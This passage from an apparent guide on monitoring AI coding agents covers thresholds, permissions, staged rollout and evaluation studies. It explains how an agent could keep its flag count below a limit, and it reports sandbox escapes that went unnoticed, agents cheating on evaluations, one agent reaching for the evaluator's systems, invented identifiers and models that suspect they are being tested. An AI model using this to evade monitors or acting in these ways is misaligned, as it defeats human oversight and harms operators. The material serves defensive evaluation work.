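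Keeping a threshold secret makes it harder for an adversary to stay just below it. Suppose the limit for each session is 3, 4 or 5 flags in 50 actions, chosen at random. An agent can be certain of avoiding an alarm only if it stays at two flags or fewer, compared with four under a fixed limit of 5. But the average chance that a stretch of 50 harmless actions reaches the limit rises from 0.3% to 3.3%, mainly because of sessions with a limit of 3. Users may also find it unfair that the monitor stops one session and lets an identical one continue.

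Concealing the flags themselves burdens harmless users less. An agent that cannot tell which actions the monitor has flagged cannot hold its count at exactly four. If 4% of its actions are flagged, it has at least a 63% chance of reaching five flags within 50 consecutive actions at some point in a 1,000-action session. A harmless agent with 2% of its actions flagged has at least a 6% chance. Silent logging therefore has an advantage over warnings for ambiguous actions, although it gives a confused agent no chance to correct itself.

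No policy should depend on keeping its thresholds secret, because the monitor's responses gradually reveal them, former employees may know them, and auditors need to see them. Jung and colleagues object to time windows for the same reason, since an attacker that knows a window's length can avoid it. The designer should make sure the harm the rules allow is acceptable even if everyone knows the rules, and treat secrecy as a small extra protection.

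### Permissions that limit harm at any score

Restricting what an agent can reach is the surest way to limit what a patient adversary can do, because the limits hold even if the monitor never raises an alert. An agent with access to 100 customer records can leak at most 100, however long it takes. If it can send data only to the company's own servers, it cannot upload a token to a public page.

The system around the agent can also undo slow damage automatically. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues compared two frequency controllers while an attacker secretly interfered with the equipment. A controller that reacted only to the current error left the frequency permanently wrong. One that also added up past errors brought it back to 60 hertz, although the attacker could still push it off briefly. Software can do something similar by regularly restoring settings from an approved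 copy, so small unauthorised changes don't build up.

Tight permissions inconvenience harmless users who need an exception. If 2% of sessions need one and each review costs $6.67, the average cost is only about 13 cents per session. The delay may matter more, particularly at night when nobody is there to approve a request. Automatic restoration can also erase a legitimate change that someone forgot to add to the approved copy.

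Permissions tend to accumulate because people add access for one task and seldom remove it afterwards. If access expires when the task ends, a slow adversary can't collect permissions over time, but users have to ask again when they need access. For an agent that handles money or private data, the repeated requests seem justified.

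## Testing the whole system before and after it goes live

The parts of a monitoring policy affect one another. If a team lowers the threshold for holds, the review queue grows, reviewers hurry, and each hold prevents less harm. A test of the classifier alone will miss effects like this, so the team also has to test the complete policy, preferably in stages that limit the damage a bad setting can do.

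### From replay to enforcement

The safest order is to run the monitor on recorded sessions, then run it on live sessions without letting it act (often called shadow mode), and then switch on its responses from mildest to most severe. The conditions below are invented starting points for the coding example, in which a company runs 10,000 sessions a day.

| Stage | What the monitor does | Move on when | Go back when |
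|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Scores recorded sessions | It catches the agreed share of known harmful sessions and meets the false-stop budgets | – |
| Shadow mode | Scores live sessions and logs what it would have done | For two weeks, flag rates match the replay and the expected holds fit the reviewers' time | Flag rates differ from the replay by more than half |
| Denials and holds | Acts on 5% of sessions, then on all | Reviewers answer 90% of holds within ten minutes, and harmless sessions finish nearly as many tasks as before | The queue outgrows the reviewers |
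| Restriction | Also removes tools | It restricts fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless sessions | It exceeds that rate |
| Termination | Also ends sessions | – | It makes five false kills in one day |

Replaying recorded runs takes little effort and shows when each alarm would have come, but it can't show how an agent would respond to a denial, because the recorded agent never received one. AISI used recorded cases to check a monitor that looks for agents cheating in its evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated the miss rate on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some cases. People probably find obvious cases more easily, which would make the estimated miss rate too low.

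Catching a handful of known cases is weak evidence that a scan works. The largest of Anthropic's scans for break-ins found all four incidents the company already knew about, which is reassuring, but a scan with that record could still miss as many as 53% of incidents.

Shadow mode tests the monitor on current work. The existing safeguards have to stay on during this stage, and the monitor should still alert a person if it detects something very serious. The team will learn almost nothing about missed harm from live traffic, because harmful sessions are so rare. At the example's base rate of 1 in 100,000, the company has about three a month. Measuring the miss rate to within ten percentage points requires about 100 harmful sessions, which would take nearly three years to collect even if somebody found every one. The team therefore needs to plant test cases.

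The team should begin enforcement on a random 5% of sessions and use the rest for comparison. If harmless sessions normally finish 90% of their tasks, the team needs about 3,800 sessions in each group to reliably detect a drop to 88%, and more if a few developers run most of the sessions.

At first, the monitor can pause a session and recommend termination, and a person can decide whether to end it. With a threshold of five flags, the company would get about 13 recommendations a month, one of them for a harmful session. The team could keep handling that workload permanently if somebody is always on call.

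The team should write down the conditions for going back before it needs them, because under pressure it will find reasons to carry on. Five false kills in a day is a reasonable trigger, because if the true rate were exactly at the budget of one a day, five or more would occur by chance on only about one day in 270.

After too many false kills, the monitor should return to a milder response. After a serious missed harm, the team should instead reduce what the agents can do, because a milder monitor would make things worse. UK AISI did this when it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its conditions for resuming were real-time monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and a review of how it designs the evaluations. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work.

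A company can also release a monitor in stages, by type of customer. When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers, it left the monitor optional for large organisations at first so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Measures for the whole policy

A detection rate leaves out most of what users and victims care about. Five other measures come closer:

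- **Harm done before the stop** is the average damage per harmful session, including the sessions that the monitor never stopped. Leaving those out would flatter a monitor that catches only the easy cases.
- **Time to containment** runs from the first harmful action until the agent can do no more harm. If the monitor revokes a token that keeps working for an hour, containment comes at the end of that hour.
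- **False kills per 1,000 sessions** counts harmless sessions that the policy ended.
- **Harmless tasks completed** is best measured against the same tasks without the monitor.
- **Reviewer load** is the time that people spend on the policy's alerts, including reviews after a kill.

The table compares two invented policies on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless test sessions. A harmful session does $50,000 of damage if nobody stops it. Policy A ends a session once the evidence is strong, while policy B holds risky actions early and lets a reviewer decide.

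| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions stopped | 80% | 80% |
| Average harm per harmful session | $26,000 | $13,200 |
| Median time to containment | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| False kills per 1,000 harmless sessions | 4 | 1 |
| Harmless tasks completed (900 without a monitor) | 896 | 880 |
| Reviewer time per 1,000 harmless sessions | 16 minutes | 120 minutes |

Policy B halves the harm, but this is a minor advantage here because only one session in 100,000 is harmful. The reduction saves about $128 per 1,000 sessions, less than the $173 spent on extra reviewing at $100 an hour. Avoiding three false kills saves another $1,200. The main drawback is that users gave up waiting on 19 harmless tasks, which went unfinished. Policy B is still the better choice unless each unfinished task costs more than about $60. If harmful sessions were 100 times as common, the difference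 in harm would matter more than everything else in the table.

Test reports often count unfinished work as "safe". *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for coding agents, warns that its "safe" label can mean either that the agent completed the task or that it stopped when permitted to. An agent that refused every request would therefore be rated safe. In one of their tests of Caper, the system that runs each command in a sealed copy first, Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting harmful outcomes, safe completions and safe refusals separately.

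They also pair each dangerous task with a harmless twin that differs only in the tool's code. A monitor that blocks both has reacted to how the task looks. The twins are a hard test, though, so the false positive rate on them will usually be higher than on ordinary work.

Each task that an agent is meant to complete should have a demonstrated, permitted solution, as *V³AST-Bench* requires. Otherwise a low completion rate may only mean that the task was impossible. AISI once accidentally set an impossible task by misconfiguring a cyber evaluation. The agent kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

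### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

An agent can still fail to complete its task safely when its unsafe actions are blocked. The best-known evidence comes from Sah and colleagues, who tested agents that handle airline bookings and retail orders, with and without a verifier that could reject an action and ask for a revision. They report that the verifier intercepted 94% of one model's unsafe proposals on retail tasks. The table gives the share of all tasks the agents completed and the share they completed without breaking a rule.

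| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The verifier rarely made unsafe work safe, and the only visible improvement was on GLM-4-9B's airline tasks. It did not turn safe work into failures, because safe completion was already close to zero without it.

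In the retail test with GPT-OSS-20B, the agent completed 21.2% of tasks unsafely without the verifier and 20.9% with it. That is hard to reconcile with the verifier blocking 94% of unsafe proposals, unless the verifier and the final audit counted different things. The audit penalised agents for using made-up identifiers. In one session without a verifier, a customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up an account under "John Doe" with an invented postcode, and the lookup succeeded. Sah and colleagues say verifiers that only read text struggle to check where an identifier came from. They propose using ordinary software to confirm that each identifier appeared earlier in the session.

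Dantas and colleagues, whose survey made the result better known, attribute it to agents finding other unsafe routes. The original paper, by Sah and colleagues, gives that explanation less support, because after nearly 85% of interventions the agent failed to find a safe alternative and either repeated itself or stalled. The survey uses "verifier tax" to mean the gap between blocked actions and safe completions, while Sah and colleagues use it to mean the overhead that verification adds. Their agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with verification, although a planning step added at the same time accounted for part of the increase.

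Both models were small, and stronger agents such as Codex recover more often, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to current agents. The reason for measuring safe completion directly still applies.

### One monitor, very different error rates

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones. A month later, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) put those rates at 19.8% and 81.0% for the same product. Both sets of figures can be right because the tests measured different things.

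Anthropic tested with ordinary work and real cases of overeager agents. Ji and colleagues wrote 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to clean up "my stale job" for a certain ticket, and put other people's jobs next to the user's. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. They then judged every action that changed something.

| Test | Harmless actions | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions | Dangerous actions missed |
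|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real work | 10,000 | 0.4% | 52 | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions | 111 | 19.8% | 142 | 81.0% |
| Ji and colleagues, only actions that the classifier checked | 69 | 31.9% | 91 | 70.3% |

Part of the difference arises because auto mode doesn't check edits to files in the project folder. In the test, the jobs and other items were entries in such files, and agents that couldn't find the usual command often edited the entries directly. These edits made up 36.8% of all actions. Teams that keep live settings in project files do face this gap, but editing a local file would not cancel a job on most real computing clusters.

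The file edits account for only about 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two miss rates. The rest comes mostly from the ambiguity. Auto mode doesn't read tool results, so it often couldn't determine whose job the agent was about to cancel. When the stakes were high, it missed fewer dangerous actions (74.7% compared with 88.1%) but blocked more harmless ones (34.8% compared with 9.2%).

The miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. One task, deleting old stored files, accounted for 78 of the 115 misses, and without it the miss rate would be 64%. Agents safely completed 29.7% of whole tasks without auto mode and 32.8% with it. The difference is four tasks out of 128, with one run each, and could easily be chance.

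A company that wants to know its own miss rate has to estimate how often its users make requests like these. If half of its dangerous actions resembled Anthropic's cases and half resembled those of Ji and colleagues, auto mode would miss about 49% of them. The measured miss rate also depends on the choice of cases when the tests use deliberate attacks. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that OpenAI had once used in production. They kept the setting and the tasks fixed, and the measured miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0%, depending only on how they made the test cases. A vendor that publishes one miss rate should also publish how it chose the cases.

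### Comparisons with and without the monitor

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

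These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so differences in flagging alone could create the gap. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, of which 63 do serious harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate is 6.3%. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because blocked actions make a session more likely to be flagged, the rate is 2.4%, even though the two modes are equally dangerous. The bias could also run the other way and hide part of auto mode's advantage. The published comparison omits the number of sessions flagged in each mode, which would help to settle this.

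The users differed too. Auto mode was still optional, and the people who chose it may have had different projects or more experience. The result is consistent with auto mode being safer and with the experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, but it is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. Randomly assigning users to the two modes and counting harm in all their sessions would give much better evidence.

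A monitor can also look effective in a test because the agent behaves well without it. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average without auto mode or any other added safeguard, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The same test was more informative about OpenAI's monitor. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic review. A team should always run its tests with the monitor off as well as on.

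### An outside retest

Developers who test a monitor on the cases they used to improve it will overrate it. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by hiring Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

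On that second set, auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the changes work on attacks beyond those it studied.

Anthropic did not publish how many harmless actions the two versions blocked in this test. Without that number, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from better judgement rather than from blocking more of everything. Anthropic also cautions that the attacks were more malicious than anything its models would do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate on real work.

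Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) raises the question of when a monitor should step in, which miss rates don't measure. The monitor can block a risky change when the agent writes it, or wait until the agent tries to run or publish it. Blocking early stops some harmless drafts, but waiting leaves fewer chances to catch harmful ones. A team can choose between the two rules for its own system by comparing how often each blocks harmless changes and how much harm is done before the monitor steps in.

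### Changes in models and tools

A test result applies to one combination of agent, tools and monitor. In the study by Davidovich and colleagues of coding agents under strict limits, the team had already chosen a version of Claude Code for the experiment when Claude Opus 5 came out. That version did not work with the new model, and every request failed before the agent could respond. The researchers excluded those runs, which a less careful team might have counted as sessions without harmful actions. They used a newer version of Claude Code for Opus 5 alone, so any difference between that model and the older ones could come partly from the software.

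A monitor can become less effective when the model it watches is replaced, even if the monitor itself hasn't changed. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December study, the institute asked models to try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, fewer than 15% of earlier models' attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with 45% for a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. That version refused to try in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

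Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests whenever a developer releases a new version of a monitor or the risk from the underlying models rises. When a company has to recalibrate a monitor because of a new model or tool, it should run the monitor through replay and shadow mode again.

Planted cases can catch changes that arrive without notice, such as a supplier updating the model behind the monitor. Suppose a team runs 20 of them a week and investigates when the monitor misses eight or more. If the miss rate stays at 17%, the monitor will miss that many by chance in about 1% of weeks. If the rate rises to 50%, the team has an 87% chance of noticing in the first week. The set needs new cases from time to time because developers will gradually tune the monitor to the old ones.

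### Agents that suspect a test

Planted cases and staged tasks show how an agent behaves in real work only if the agent treats them as real. UK AISI found in December 2026 that this is often doubtful. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic's audit of the model examined its internal activity as well as its text. The online writer cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that suspicion of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

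An agent that suspects it is being tested may act more carefully, in which case the tests understate the harm it would do in real use. It may also take more risks because it thinks nothing is real. Before the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude had been told as part of the evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access. cheema's main criticism is that Anthropic measures how often suspicion occurs but gives little or no estimate of how it affects behaviour in either direction.

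The problem mainly affects estimates of how often agents misbehave, obey warnings or give up after a denial, because these depend on whether the agent believes it is being tested. It doesn't affect whether a monitor recognises a dangerous command in a recorded session. These behavioural estimates feed into the base rate and the rules for retries, so a team should take them from live sessions where it can, starting with the small random share in the first stage of enforcement. If it has to use a staged test, the team can run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test, such as placeholder names and an empty project history, and report how much the agent's behaviour changes.
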